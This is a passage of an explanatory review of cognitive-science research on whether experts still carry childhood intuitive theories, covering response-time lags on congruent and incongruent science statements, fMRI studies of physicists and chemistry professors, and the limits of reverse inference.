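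Dropping sentences because of how one group in the experiment answered them is questionable, since the selection itself lowers that group's error rate. It probably made little difference to the effect of speed. Even if every scientist in both conditions had accepted all three dropped sentences, acceptance over the full 30 would have been about 36% at speed and 24% without a time limit, shrinking the gap only from 14 points to about 13. The three sentences matter more as evidence about language, because they show that experts with plenty of time can accept purpose wording about rocks and steam. It's hard to be sure that the other 27 sentences were free of the same looseness.

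Several of those 27 sentences have a harmless reading. When biologists say that birds have wings in order to fly, they mean that natural selection favoured wings because of flight. A reader might interpret the sentence about lemurs adapting in order to avoid extinction in the same way. Five of the sentences use "so that", which can introduce a result as well as a purpose. For example, trees do produce oxygen, with the result that animals can breathe.

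Some of the controls are relevant to this objection. Doorbells do make dogs bark, so a person who took "in order to" to mean "with the result that" should accept the sentence about doorbells. People generally did well on the controls, which suggests that they didn't read purpose wording so loosely everywhere. But everyone knows what a doorbell is for, which makes the wrong purpose easy to reject. The ozone layer has no purpose, so people can't reject a false one by comparing it with the true one.

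Some scientists may have read the sentences as claims about effects, not purposes. That would explain the 15% better than the rise to 29% under time pressure, because a scientist can read a sentence that way at any speed. Haste might still encourage such readings. In 3.2 seconds, a person may check only whether the two halves of a sentence are related, see that trees, oxygen and breathing are, and press "true". That person would have misjudged the sentence without believing that trees exist for the sake of animals.

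Other researchers explain more generally why purpose explanations appeal to people. Liquin and Lombrozo (2018) argue that people judge these explanations by how well a thing's structure fits its supposed function. An ozone layer is well suited to blocking ultraviolet light, so a sentence saying it exists for that purpose sounds right whether or not anyone designed it. Roberts and colleagues cite one of Liquin and Lombrozo's experiments as an exception to the usual effect of speed. De Smedt and De Cruz draw on Kant, who thought that people can guide their study of nature by treating it as if it had purposes, without claiming that it does. On both accounts, purpose explanations would be a useful habit of adult thought, which scientists might have no reason to lose.

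Another proposal is that purpose explanations appeal to people because they draw attention to relationships. "Earthworms tunnel underground in order to aerate the soil" connects worms with the soil they live in, while an explanation based on moisture and food is only about the worms. Rottman and colleagues tested this idea in China, where earlier research had found that adults more often group things by their relationships, such as monkeys with bananas. If the proposal were right, the Chinese students should have accepted more purpose explanations than American students, but they accepted markedly fewer. The comparison is rough because the language and the time limit differed, but it counts against the proposal.

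Some people, though, evidently mean purpose claims literally. Lewry, Kelemen and Lombrozo (2023) found that the belief that humans exist for a purpose is associated with moral condemnation, which a claim about effects alone wouldn't justify. Davenport and Coley (2025), in *Means to an end*, propose that people who prefer purpose explanations assume that consequences were intended, and that this affects their moral judgements. True-or-false answers can't show whether physicists mean it literally when they accept a sentence about trees and oxygen. Researchers could ask scientists to explain the sentences they accepted, or replace "in order to" with "which has the effect of" in half of the sentences and see whether time pressure still affects the answers.

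## Science professors judging statements from ten fields

Humanities scholars rejected false purpose explanations as often as physical scientists did, perhaps because a careful reader can reject them without knowing any science. Shtulman and Valcarcel built their test from questions that careful reading alone can't answer, such as whether sound travels through metal or whether a cold penny is denser than a hot one. Shtulman and Harrington later gave this test to science professors and humanities professors.

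The 200 statements come from ten fields, with 20 in each: astronomy, evolution, fractions, genetics, germs, matter, mechanics, physiology, thermodynamics and waves. Children have mistaken theories about fractions as well as about nature. They treat fractions like whole numbers, so they think 1/30 is greater than 1/13.

Each field covers five concepts. In astronomy these are planets, stars, the solar system, the phases of the moon and the seasons. In matter they are mass, weight, density, divisibility and the atom. Each concept has four statements, one true under both the intuitive and the scientific theory, one false under both, one true only under the intuitive theory, and one true only under the scientific theory.

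### A log, a shadow, a grain of sand and an idea

Each of the four statements about divisibility says that something can be cut in half. In the intuitive theory of matter, things are material if people can see or feel them, whereas in the scientific theory they are material if they are made of particles.

- **A log.** People can see and feel a log, and it is made of particles. Both theories make the statement true, so it is congruent.
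- **A shadow.** People can see a shadow, so intuition treats it as a thing that someone could cut. In physics a shadow is only a region that light doesn't reach. The statement is false and incongruent.
- **A grain of sand.** A grain seems too small to divide, but it contains an enormous number of atoms. The statement is true and incongruent.
- **An idea.** Nobody can see or touch an idea, and it isn't made of particles. The statement is false and congruent.

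(A note in Shtulman and Harrington's paper mistakenly gives both incongruent types the same description, as scientifically true but intuitively false. Their text describes both correctly.)

The useful comparisons are between statements with the same correct answer. If the intuitive theory still interferes, people should take longer to judge the statement about the grain of sand than the one about the log, and longer for the shadow than the idea. Averaging over all the concepts, Shtulman and Harrington found a lag of 0.55 seconds for true statements and 0.40 seconds for false ones.

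### How widespread the lag was among students

People saw the name of a field and then judged its 20 statements in random order. The name should have reminded them of what they had learned at school, so any trouble they still had with incongruent statements is more surprising. The 65 students in the 2011 version also rated their confidence after each answer. Their average rating was 4.1 out of 5, and their most common rating was "100% certain", although they got more than a third of the incongruent statements wrong. Many of the students therefore probably believed their wrong answers.

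*Scientific knowledge suppresses but does not supplant earlier intuitions* reported a larger version in 2012, with 150 undergraduates at Occidental College in Los Angeles. They scored between 59% and 89% overall, according to Bonar, writing for the college. The lag averaged almost half a second, according to Scientific American's *Your Scientific Reasoning Is More Flawed Than You Think*. The conflict appeared for 43 of the 50 concepts (86%) and in virtually every student.

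Shtulman and Harrington also found slower answers to incongruent statements for 43 of the 50 concepts. If intuition made no difference, chance would produce slower answers for about 25. The result makes it unlikely that only a few childhood ideas are this persistent, which the experiments on living things and on purpose could not rule out because each tested a single misconception.

Shtulman and Harrington also use this breadth to argue that whole theories survive, not just isolated false beliefs. People had trouble with at least four of the five concepts in every field, and the two researchers take this as a sign that the concepts are connected. This is weak evidence, because the experimenters chose concepts that people get wrong. Five separate false beliefs about heat would produce the same result as one false theory of heat. The researchers also argue that scientists show the lag, and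 that scientists' beliefs are unlikely to be fragmented. But a physicist could have a coherent theory of heat and still retain a stray association between coats and warmth.

The evidence that old theories fade with time is also weak. Shtulman and Valcarcel expected less interference in fields where children usually adopt the scientific view before age ten, such as germs and physiology, than in fields where they do so later or never, such as evolution and mechanics. As predicted, the gap in accuracy between congruent and incongruent statements was smaller in the early fields (19 percentage points) than in the late ones (23).

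Response times did not clearly fit this pattern. Shtulman and Valcarcel report an average lag of 507 milliseconds in the late fields and 375 in the early ones, but the lags they list for the five late fields average only 300 milliseconds. The lags that Shtulman and Harrington list for their students also average less in the late fields (320 milliseconds) than in the early ones (410).

### Forty more years did not shorten the lag

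Shtulman and Harrington compared 104 students aged 18 to 22 with 48 adults aged 50 to 87. They saw two reasons to expect a smaller lag in the older group. The older adults had learned the science decades earlier, so their intuitive theories had more time to fade, and they had more chances to use what they learned.

The lag was in fact larger, at 0.69 seconds for the older adults and 0.36 for the students. The fields differed a great deal:

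| Field | Students' lag (seconds) | Older adults' lag (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 0.84 | 2.11 |
| Thermodynamics | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Physiology | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Waves | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| Evolution | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| Genetics | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Matter | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| Astronomy | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Mechanics | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Germs | 0.07 | 0.23 |

Some of the difference between the age groups comes from general slowing. Averaged over the ten fields, the older adults took about 27% longer than the students on congruent statements. If everything took them 27% longer, the students' lag of 0.36 seconds would become 0.46 seconds, still well short of the observed 0.69.

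Fractions account for much of the remaining difference between the age groups. Without them, the average lags would be 0.54 seconds for the older adults and 0.31 for the students. Adjusting for general slowing would raise the students' figure to about 0.40, leaving only about 0.14 seconds of the difference unexplained. The difference was statistically significant only in fractions, evolution, matter and physiology. In genetics, the students had the longer lag.

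These results count against the idea that intuitive theories fade from disuse. Shtulman and Harrington suggest that everyday life may keep the theories in use. People talk about sunsets and warm coats, and a coat feels as if it produces heat. In their forty extra years of knowing the science, older adults have also kept hearing and feeling these things. The results don't show that a person's lag grows with age, because the two groups went to school in different decades and may have learned different science.

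### Are scientists "no more immune"?

The older group included ten science professors and eleven humanities professors from Occidental College. The other 27 came from the local community and included an accountant and a therapist.

| Older adults | College courses in science and mathematics | Accuracy gap | Response lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 science professors | 15.9 | 9 points | 0.46 seconds |
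| 11 humanities professors | 4.2 | 13 points | 0.82 seconds |
| 27 non-professors | 3.9 | 20 points | 0.72 seconds |

The science professors were more accurate than both other groups on both congruent and incongruent statements. The humanities professors had spent as long in education and done similar work, so the science professors' higher scores probably reflect knowledge of science. Kelemen and her colleagues found no such advantage when they tested purpose explanations.

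Shtulman and Harrington conclude that scientists are "no more immune" to the conflict between science and intuition than non-scientists, because the lag did not differ significantly between the three groups. The scientists were not immune, but "no more immune" also implies that training made no difference, and a sample of ten professors is too small to show that.

The science professors had the smallest lag, a little over half that of the humanities professors. If the three groups had equal lags, differences this large would still arise by chance about 22% of the time, so the result is compatible with equality. It is also compatible with a large benefit from training. The paper's test statistics imply that individual people's lags had a standard deviation of about half a second, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.1 to 0.8 seconds for the difference between the humanities and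 science professors. At the low end of that range, scientific training slightly lengthens the lag, and at the high end it removes nearly all of it.

The same rough calculation puts the science professors' lag between about 0.15 and 0.77 seconds. This is fairly good evidence that they had some lag, but poor evidence that it was as large as everyone else's.

The accuracy results are clearer. The gap between congruent and incongruent statements was 20 points among non-professors and 9 among science professors, a significant difference. Shtulman and Harrington acknowledge that intuition matters less to accuracy the more science a person knows, but they leave this out of their summary. The summary is also hard to reconcile with the 2011 paper, in which Shtulman and Valcarcel pointed out that biologists had less trouble classifying plants than undergraduates did.

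The way Shtulman and Harrington measured the lag may also have put the scientists at a disadvantage, because they counted only correct answers. A science professor who slowly works out a difficult incongruent statement adds a long time to the average, while the time of someone who gets it wrong is left out. They found the same effects when they included wrong answers, so this probably isn't a serious problem.

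Bonar reports that in the 2012 study, students with more expertise in a field took longer to judge its incongruent statements than students with less. Scientific American cites a similar result as evidence against a simpler explanation of the lag, that people have only a weak link to counterintuitive scientific facts. But the pattern did not hold up. Young and colleagues note that Shtulman and Harrington found no relationship between speed and accuracy on these statements, and the science professors were both the most accurate and the fastest of the older adults.

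The test was self-paced, so the professors' lag did not depend on a deadline. The test does not show how many incongruent statements they would get wrong under a deadline.

### Statements that an expert might dispute

*An understanding of falling bodies across schooling and experience* points out that a lag shows interference only if the paired statements are equally complex. Shtulman and Valcarcel matched the wording of their statements, but not how much thought each one needs or how firmly an expert would agree with the official answer.

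For example, the answer key counts "Sound travels through foam" as false on both the intuitive and the scientific theory, but foam only dampens sound, and some of it gets through. A physicist who knows this might hesitate, or press "true" and be marked wrong. Because the statement counts as congruent, either response would make the physicist look slower or less accurate on congruent statements. That would shrink the lag or the accuracy gap, making the interference from old beliefs look smaller than it is.

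Several incongruent statements have the opposite flaw:

- "Pressure produces heat" counts as true. Compressing a gas does heat it, but a gas cylinder kept at a steady pressure stays at room temperature.
- "Fire is composed of matter" counts as false, presumably because fire is a process. Yet a flame consists of hot gas and glowing soot.
- "Being cold can make a person sick" counts as false because germs cause colds. A person who gets cold enough will still develop hypothermia.
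- "Heat increases an object's weight" counts as false, but according to relativity a hot object is very slightly heavier than the same object when cold.

Someone with basic scientific knowledge can answer all four quickly. An expert may pause because an exception comes to mind, even if no childhood belief is involved. Statements like these would lengthen scientists' lag in particular and might hide some of the benefit of their training. They could also explain why the more expert students in 2012 were slower.

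Other incongruent statements take more working out. Most people can judge "steel is denser than foam" from memory. To judge "cold pennies are denser than hot pennies", they have to recall that metal expands when heated, notice that the penny's mass stays the same, and infer that its density falls. Difficulty varies even within the set about cutting things in half, since a person may wonder what blade could cut a grain of sand but probably wouldn't wonder that about a log.

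The problem may be worst for fractions, the field with the longest lag. One congruent statement is "12/13 is greater than 1/13", and its incongruent partner is "1/13 is greater than 1/30". The fractions differ by about 0.85 in the first statement and 0.04 in the second. People compare numbers faster when the numbers are far apart, so they should be slower on the incongruent statement even if they never had a mistaken theory of fractions. This affects only ordering, one of the five concepts.

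Incongruent statements may differ from congruent ones in a consistent way, which averaging over many concepts would not remove. To write an incongruent statement, an experimenter needs a case that intuition gets wrong, and such cases tend to be unusual. Shadows and cold pennies are less typical subjects for a question about matter than logs and steel. The lag on 43 concepts may therefore partly reflect a consistent difference in difficulty. The significance tests don't address this problem, because they assess whether the lag generalizes to other people, not to other statements.

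Researchers could check this fairly easily. Borchert (2016), in *User Manual*, describes a software version of the test that uses the published statements and takes about 15 minutes. Scientists could first review the statements in their own field without hurrying and mark any whose official answer they dispute. Other people could rate how familiar each statement's subject is and how many steps it takes to reach the answer. If experts still showed a lag on the remaining statements, an old belief would be a much better explanation for it.

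Borchert also writes that the framework behind the test cannot satisfactorily explain why some people answer incongruent statements faster than congruent ones. Ordinary differences between statements can easily explain this. Someone who is slow to judge the foam statement but recognises the answer about metal at once would show this result for that concept, whatever they believed as a child.

### Professors tested outside and inside their own fields

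Even with perfect statements, the ten professors would be an imperfect test of expertise because their professional knowledge covered only some of the ten fields, as Young and colleagues point out. A psychologist may not have thought about the phases of the moon since school, and a geologist has little reason to think about dominant genes. The average lag of 0.46 seconds therefore includes answers in fields where the professors were well-educated adults rather than experts.

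A better analysis would compare each professor's lag inside and outside their own field, which would also control for the large differences in speed between people. But each field has only ten incongruent statements, so ten professors would provide at most about 100 such answers in their own fields, and fewer after excluding wrong answers. A useful version of this study would need many more professors or many more statements per field.

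*Coexistence of Misconceptions and Scientific Conceptions in Chemistry Professors* (2020) tested experts only on the subject they teach. Researchers in Quebec modelled the test on Shtulman and Valcarcel's and gave it to 17 chemistry professors in a brain scanner. All the professors had at least five years' experience, and they had taught for 14 years on average. They judged 40 pairs of statements about chemistry, with up to ten seconds for each statement, and took longer over the incongruent ones, for which intuitive and scientific theories give different answers.

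This largely answers the objection that experts are slow only because they are outside their field. It is less clear that a theory formed before their schooling slowed the professors down. One of the test's misconceptions is that an acid's strength depends on its concentration, when it depends on how readily the acid gives up hydrogen ions. Young children have no theory about that, and the researchers themselves cite the view that many chemistry misconceptions come from earlier lessons.

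Teaching might even keep such mistakes fresh in professors' minds. The researchers chose professors partly because professors deal with students' misconceptions every day. A professor who corrects the same error every year could hesitate over it because students keep making it, whatever the professor once believed.

The order of the statements raises a further doubt. The researchers presented them in blocks of four, all congruent or all incongruent. They added some mixed blocks to disguise this but left those out of the analysis. A professor who noticed two tricky statements in a row could have slowed down for the next two out of caution. Shtulman and Harrington avoided this problem by shuffling the statements within each field.

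The chemistry researchers also warn that studies that find no lag may never be published, so the agreement among published studies could overstate how reliably experts show one. Because they tested only professors, their results can't show whether 14 years of teaching chemistry had shortened the lag.

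## Physicists in the brain scanner

The chemistry professors judged their statements in a scanner because a slow answer doesn't show what caused the delay, and the person who gave it usually doesn't know either. *A Systematic Review of MRI Neuroimaging for Education Research* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) mentions the argument that experts who get such questions right can't report any interference, so interviews and questionnaires miss it. Researchers hoped a scan could detect it. If the brain regions involved in holding back a tempting response are more active when people judge incongruent statements, those people may be holding back an old belief.

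Allaire-Duquette, Brault Foisy and colleagues (2021), in *An fMRI study of scientists with a Ph.D. in physics*, looked for this in 25 physicists. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks the oxygen level of the blood. The level in a brain region rises a few seconds after its nerve cells become more active. Researchers subtract the signal for one task or group from the signal for another, so "more active" always means more active than during another task or in another group.

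Three regions come up repeatedly. The inferior frontal gyrus lies low on the side of the frontal lobe, and the middle frontal gyrus lies above it. The anterior cingulate cortex is on the inner surface, where the two halves of the brain face each other. All three tend to become more active during tests of inhibition such as the Stroop task.

### Students watching balls and circuits

The first scans of this kind compared physics students with other students. In an experiment that Dunbar, Fugelsang and Stein discussed in 2007, students watched films of two balls of different sizes falling. Time's *Brilliant* describes a "Newtonian" film, in which the balls landed together, and a "naive" film, in which the larger ball landed first. According to The Varsity's *learning from our mistakes* (2010), the anterior cingulate was more active in students without physics training when the balls fell at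 the same rate, and in physics students when the larger ball fell faster.

Many researchers think the anterior cingulate responds to errors and conflicts. If so, each group reacted to the film it thought was wrong, and the physics students had come to expect the correct result. That fits replacement at least as well as coexistence, because people who were still inclined toward the old belief might have reacted to the Newtonian film too. The case for suppression depends on a different region, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which includes much of the middle frontal gyrus. I'm a Scientist, a website where scientists answer questions, reports that the physics students showed activity there.

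The anterior cingulate can respond to a conflict even when no childhood belief is involved. Allaire-Duquette and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which Fugelsang and Dunbar asked medical students to evaluate data about a drug. The region was more active when the data contradicted a plausible theory of how well the drug worked. The students had only just heard about the drug, so they had no intuitive theory of it.

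Two later studies looked at specific misconceptions. Masson and colleagues (2014) showed pictures of simple electric circuits to physics undergraduates and to arts and humanities students who had never taken physics in high school or college. Some of the pictures tempted students to think a single wire from a battery can light a bulb. The physics students had more activity in all three frontal regions, and also in the angular gyrus, towards the back of the brain. Brault Foisy and colleagues (2015) used films of falling objects. Physics students who judged them correctly had more activity in the inferior and middle frontal gyri than humanities students who still believed that heavier objects fall faster. The anterior cingulate did not contribute significantly.

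Both studies compared people who knew the answer with people who didn't, so they can't isolate suppression. A physics student has to remember that current needs a complete loop and then trace the wires to check for one. A student who believes that one wire is enough has less to do. The extra frontal activity could come from remembering and checking, even if the physics student is no longer inclined to accept the single wire. Allaire-Duquette and colleagues used a better comparison, between congruent and incongruent statements judged by the same person. Their participants were also far more experienced than undergraduates.

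### Twenty-five physicists and 128 statements

All 25 participants had a PhD in physics, and 17 were university professors. Their average age was 45. Each judged 64 statements about physics and 64 about biology, half congruent and half incongruent. For example, "a campfire contains thermal energy" is congruent, while "an ice cube contains thermal energy" is incongruent because people tend to think that only hot things contain thermal energy, although the atoms in ice are moving too. Participants had up to ten seconds per statement and were told to be fast and accurate.

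The researchers matched the two kinds of statement closely in length. The congruent statements contained 566 words and 833 syllables, and the incongruent ones 568 words and 832 syllables. The statements were easy enough for a typical seventh grader to read, and physicists and biologists helped to check them.

| Statements | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Physics, congruent | 96.3% | 3.54 seconds |
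| Physics, incongruent | 80.6% | 4.18 seconds |
| Biology, congruent | 89.6% | 3.18 seconds |
| Biology, incongruent | 76.4% | 3.46 seconds |

The physicists therefore had a lag of 0.64 seconds in physics and 0.27 seconds in biology. They also got about six of the 32 incongruent physics statements wrong on average, compared with about one of the 32 congruent ones. These errors are surprising, since the statements were short and about their own field, and the time limit was more than twice as long as they usually needed.

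The chemistry professors did even worse on incongruent statements. According to *Coexistence of Misconceptions and Scientific Conceptions in Chemistry Professors*, they were right on 71.5% of them, compared with 96.3% of congruent statements. Their lag was 0.57 seconds on pairs where they judged both statements correctly. Some of their errors, like some of the physicists', may come from experts who disputed the official answer, but that seems unlikely to explain all of them, because specialists had checked both sets of statements.

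### A longer lag in their own field

The physicists had a smaller lag in biology than in physics. The 95% confidence intervals, 0.16 to 0.39 seconds in biology and 0.52 to 0.76 in physics, don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to which physicists happened to take part. Young and colleagues complained that the best-known studies had tested experts outside their speciality, but if that were the main reason experts are slow, the physicists should have had a larger lag in biology.

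This answers most of the complaint, though a physicist who works on lasers may still rarely have to decide whether ice contains thermal energy.

Allaire-Duquette and colleagues suggest that the physicists reasoned more about the concepts when the subject was their own. That is plausible, and any extra time spent on expert reasoning would not be a sign of a childhood belief. The result may therefore not mean that expertise makes the interference worse.

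People should also have less conflict in a field they know less well, because conflict requires two competing answers. A physicist who never learned the correct biology has only the intuitive answer and can give it quickly. However, this can't explain much here, because the physicists were right on 76.4% of the incongruent biology statements, only about four percentage points less than in physics.

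A simpler explanation is that the physics statements differed from the biology statements. Allaire-Duquette and colleagues did not match the two sets for number of words or syllables, and they caution that the comparison is speculative. Even congruent physics statements took the physicists about a third of a second longer than congruent biology statements. Slower reading alone can't account for the larger lag in physics, since incongruent statements took 18% longer than congruent ones in physics and only 9% longer in biology. But the incongruent physics statements may also have required more reasoning.

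Other results also suggest that the choice of statements matters. Allaire-Duquette and colleagues note that Shtulman and Legare (2020) also found a larger lag in physics than in biology, and attributed it to their participants knowing less about matter than about living things. If people who know little physics and people with physics PhDs both have a larger lag in physics, expertise is probably not the cause. The difference also varies between studies, so it isn't a fixed feature of the two subjects. The students Shtulman and Harrington tested had an average lag of 0.34 seconds over matter, mechanics, waves and thermodynamics, and 0.32 seconds over germs, physiology, genetics and evolution.

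Giving the same 128 statements to biologists with PhDs would help explain why the physicists had a longer lag in physics. If expertise lengthens the lag, the biologists should have a longer lag in biology. If the physics statements are trickier, the biologists should also have a longer lag in physics. The physicists' results are good evidence that experts have a lag in their own field, but without a comparison group they can't show whether training made it longer or shorter.

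Like the chemistry study, which came from the same Montreal university, this one presented the statements in blocks of four of the same kind. That order might also have exaggerated the lag in both fields.

### Which brain differences passed a strict test

An fMRI analysis divides the brain into tens of thousands of small cubes, called voxels, and runs a statistical test on each one. If researchers test 50,000 voxels and accept any result with a probability below 0.005, they can expect about 250 false positives. Researchers therefore often correct for the number of tests, for instance by accepting only clusters of neighbouring voxels too large to be likely by chance.

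Versteeg, Hafkemeijer and colleagues (2020) point out in *An Understanding of (Mis)Understanders* that most earlier studies, including Dunbar's, Masson's and Brault Foisy's, had no corrected results in the regions associated with inhibition. The chemistry study also used an uncorrected threshold. Its researchers say the small sample and the number of pairs they had to discard may explain why their results did not reach the stricter standard.

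The physicist study did better in this respect. When Allaire-Duquette and colleagues combined physics and biology, two clusters remained more active for incongruent statements after correction. One peaked in the left inferior frontal gyrus and extended into the anterior cingulate. The other was near the midline, towards the top of the frontal lobe.

The results for physics alone are weaker. Incongruent statements produced more activity in both middle frontal gyri, the left inferior frontal gyrus, the supplementary motor area and two other regions, but these results, like those for biology alone, were not corrected for multiple comparisons. The claim that physicists suppress naive ideas about physics in particular, rather than naive ideas in general, therefore relies on weaker evidence.

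The paper's coordinates add to this concern. Allaire-Duquette and colleagues emphasise that the inferior frontal gyrus was active in both fields, and take this as a sign that it is central to overcoming naive ideas. But the peaks for the two fields were about four centimetres apart. The peak of the corrected cluster in that gyrus was less than a centimetre from the biology peak, so the cluster may mostly reflect statements outside the physicists' speciality.

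The other corrected cluster fits the physics results better. Its peak was in the supplementary motor area, about half a centimetre from the physicists' strongest response to incongruent physics statements. This area helps to prepare voluntary movements, and researchers have linked its front part to inhibition. The chemistry professors had more activity there too. The chemistry researchers suggest that the professors may have first been inclined to press the wrong button and then had to plan a new movement. That would still be a form of interference, but hesitating between two buttons for some other reason might produce the same activity.

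Even the corrected results used a lenient initial threshold. Allaire-Duquette and colleagues selected voxels with p-values below 0.005 before checking cluster size, although the guidance they cite generally recommends 0.001. They acknowledge that the lenient threshold produces large clusters spanning several structures. A large cluster probably contains a real difference somewhere, but the result doesn't show where.

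Only the anterior cingulate showed a significant difference between the two fields. It responded more to incongruent statements than to congruent ones in biology, but not in physics. This result did pass correction. Allaire-Duquette and colleagues had expected this pattern in both fields, and they suggest that the physicists were less sure of their answers in biology. The physicists got more statements wrong in biology than in physics, but they could only press "correct" or "incorrect", so the study did not directly measure how sure they were.

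The anterior cingulate probably didn't cause most of the lag. The lag was more than twice as long in physics, where the anterior cingulate showed no significant difference.

### From a brain region to a mental process

Allaire-Duquette and colleagues observed activity in certain regions and inferred that the physicists were inhibiting something. This is a reverse inference, which works back from active regions to a mental process, whereas an ordinary experiment starts with a known mental task and finds out which regions it activates. In 2006 the psychologist Russell Poldrack set out the main objection to reverse inference, that the same region may be active in many different processes.

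Activity in a brain region is weaker evidence of inhibition the more often the region becomes active for other reasons. Suppose, for illustration, that a region becomes more active in 80% of the comparisons that involve inhibition and in 60% of those that don't. Someone who put the probability of inhibition at 50% should raise it only to 57% after seeing the region become more active, because 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6) is about 0.57. If the figure for comparisons without inhibition were 10% instead of 60%, the same result would raise the probability to 89%.

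These frontal regions often seem to be active during other mental processes too. Versteeg and colleagues repeat a joke among researchers that the anterior cingulate is involved in almost everything. The inferior frontal gyrus also helps people retrieve facts and word meanings from memory, and the middle frontal gyrus helps them keep information in mind. An incongruent statement could make all of these processes more demanding. A physicist judging the ice cube has to remember what thermal energy is and apply the definition to an unusual example, whether or not the idea that only hot things have thermal energy interferes.

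Researchers have interpreted very similar results differently. Nelson and colleagues (2007) scanned novices and experts in chemistry while they chose between pictures of evaporation. In the correct pictures the molecules stayed whole, and in the incorrect ones they broke apart. The experts used frontal regions more, which Nelson and colleagues attributed to working memory and the retrieval of knowledge. The Quebec chemistry researchers discuss this interpretation but prefer to explain the activity by inhibition, partly because the professors also used the supplementary motor area. This reason is weak, because they also suggest that activity there may only reflect a change of finger.

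Uncertainty is another possible explanation. Potvin, Turmel and Masson (2014), in *Linking neuroscientific research on decision making to the educational context*, scanned 22 arts and humanities students who had never taken optional science courses. The students judged 288 pictures of electric circuits, pressing one of four buttons to show both their answer and whether they were certain of it. When uncertain, they took 0.82 seconds longer and were right 49% of the time, so they were essentially guessing. Uncertain answers came with more activity in the anterior cingulate, in the superior frontal gyrus, and in an area covering parts of the left insula and inferior frontal gyrus. These comparisons were uncorrected too.

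Activity in the last of those areas peaked only about 1.2 centimetres from the peak that the chemistry researchers reported in the professors' left ventrolateral prefrontal cortex and interpreted as a sign of inhibition. Potvin and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the circuit study with physics students, acknowledge that differences between experts and novices might be differences between uncertain and certain answers. They add that uncertainty could come from a conflict between two ideas. But it could also come from not knowing the answer, as the students' accuracy suggests.

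Potvin and colleagues also looked for inhibition directly by comparing students' correct and incorrect answers, using only the answers students were certain of. If students had to overcome a misconception to answer correctly, the regions associated with inhibition should have been more active during correct answers, but they were not. Areas involved in visual attention and spatial processing were more active, so these students may have got the circuits right by looking at them more carefully. Potvin and colleagues suggest that inhibition may appear only once people have some expertise. That is possible, but many of the correct answers may not have required students to overcome anything, since they were right only 56% of the time when they were certain.

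Allaire-Duquette and colleagues discuss the problem of reverse inference at some length and recommend treating their findings with "considerable caution", but they argue that a well-designed task can make the inference stronger. Their comparison removes whatever congruent and incongruent statements have in common, such as reading a short sentence and pressing a button, but not the extra difficulty of incongruent statements, the extra time they took or any extra doubt they caused. It also doesn't seem to remove the effect of mistakes, because the researchers analysed whole blocks of statements and physicists made about five times as many mistakes on incongruent physics statements as on congruent ones. The chemistry study avoided this last problem by leaving out any pair in which a professor had made a mistake.

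Other researchers sometimes leave out these cautions when they cite the scans. *Priming Counterintuitive Scientific Ideas*, for example, describes the studies by Masson and Brault Foisy as convergent with the response-time evidence, "presumably because intuitive responses must be inhibited". But the scans and the lags are less independent than this suggests. Anything that makes incongruent statements harder would affect both, so they could agree even if nobody was suppressing a childhood belief.

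A better comparison would include statements that are as hard as the incongruent ones but don't conflict with intuition, such as obscure facts about the melting points of metals. Physicists could also say how sure they were of each answer. If incongruent statements still produced more activity in the inferior frontal gyrus than neutral statements that took as long and caused as much doubt, the case for inhibition would be much stronger.

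### A study that did not find inhibition

Versteeg and colleagues looked for the same effect in students at Leiden University Medical Center, using a corrected threshold. The students watched short films of a blood cell moving through a vessel. Blood speeds up where a vessel narrows, because the same volume has to pass through a smaller opening, but many people think it slows down, as traffic does where a road narrows. Of the 47 students in the analysis, 20 consistently gave the right answer and 27 consistently gave the wrong one. Other films showed a vessel of constant width, and almost everyone judged these correctly.

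The students who understood blood flow did not have more activity than the others anywhere in the brain. Both groups used regions associated with inhibition, even while watching blood move at a steady speed through an ordinary vessel, when there was no misconception to suppress. This is direct evidence that activity in these regions, on its own, is a poor sign that someone is overcoming a false belief. Versteeg and colleagues think the activity may reflect memory retrieval instead.

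The Leiden result is weaker evidence that people don't suppress misconceptions at all. The students who understood blood flow took about 2.5 seconds whether or not the vessel narrowed, so they showed no delay that inhibition could explain. They also judged more than 40 films of narrowed vessels that all depended on the same fact. After the first few, they could have followed a simple rule, that faster is right and slower is wrong, without thinking about traffic again. Versteeg and colleagues also say they can't be sure these students ever had the misconception. The physicists, by contrast, judged statements about many different concepts and were considerably slower on the incongruent ones, so the Leiden result doesn't rule out inhibition in physicists.

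## Teachers and mathematicians on tasks they practise

The Leiden students who understood blood flow answered without delay, perhaps because more than 40 films in a row tested the same fact. Practising one judgement might therefore remove a lag that a general scientific education does not. We can't tell from the biologists and physicists, because few of them regularly practise the judgements they were tested on. Science teachers, however, explain floating and sinking to one class after another, and mathematicians use fractions and subtraction all the time. If they still hesitate or make mistakes, lack of practice is a less likely reason.

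### Which ball will float

A solid ball floats in water if it is less dense than water, and density is mass divided by volume. The tempting rule that big, heavy things sink fails for a wooden ball 20 centimetres across, which weighs about 2.5 kilograms and floats. A lead ball 2 centimetres across weighs less than 50 grams and sinks.

Potvin and colleagues (2015) and Potvin and Cyr (2017) used this conflict to test people of different ages. Young, Geddes and colleagues summarise how adults respond in *Tensions Between Science and Intuition in School-Age Children*. Adults judge that a wooden ball is more likely to float than a lead ball of the same size. When the wooden ball is large and the lead ball is small, they give the same answer but take reliably longer.

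This comparison is cleaner than most of those in the statement tests, because only the sizes change, while the materials, the question and the correct answer stay the same. The amount of conflict between size and material also varies. They suggest the same answer when the lead ball is larger, size suggests no answer when the balls are the same size, and the two suggest different answers when the wooden ball is larger. If a belief about size causes the delay, people should take longer to answer in each successive case.

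A delay could still arise without any belief about sinking. A large ball draws attention, and people may need a moment to ignore its size whatever the question is. Asking people which ball is made of wood would test this. If they were just as slow to pick out a large wooden ball beside a small lead one, the delay would come from looking at the balls rather than from a theory of floating.

Potvin and Cyr tested preschoolers, elementary and secondary students, and science teachers. Allaire-Duquette and colleagues report that the teachers were faster and more accurate than all the younger groups, which they take as a sign that naive ideas become less prevalent with age and expertise. Young, Geddes and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that high school science teachers still experience the conflict. Both can be true, since a teacher can do better than a child on every pair of balls and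 still be slower on the pairs where size misleads than on the other pairs.

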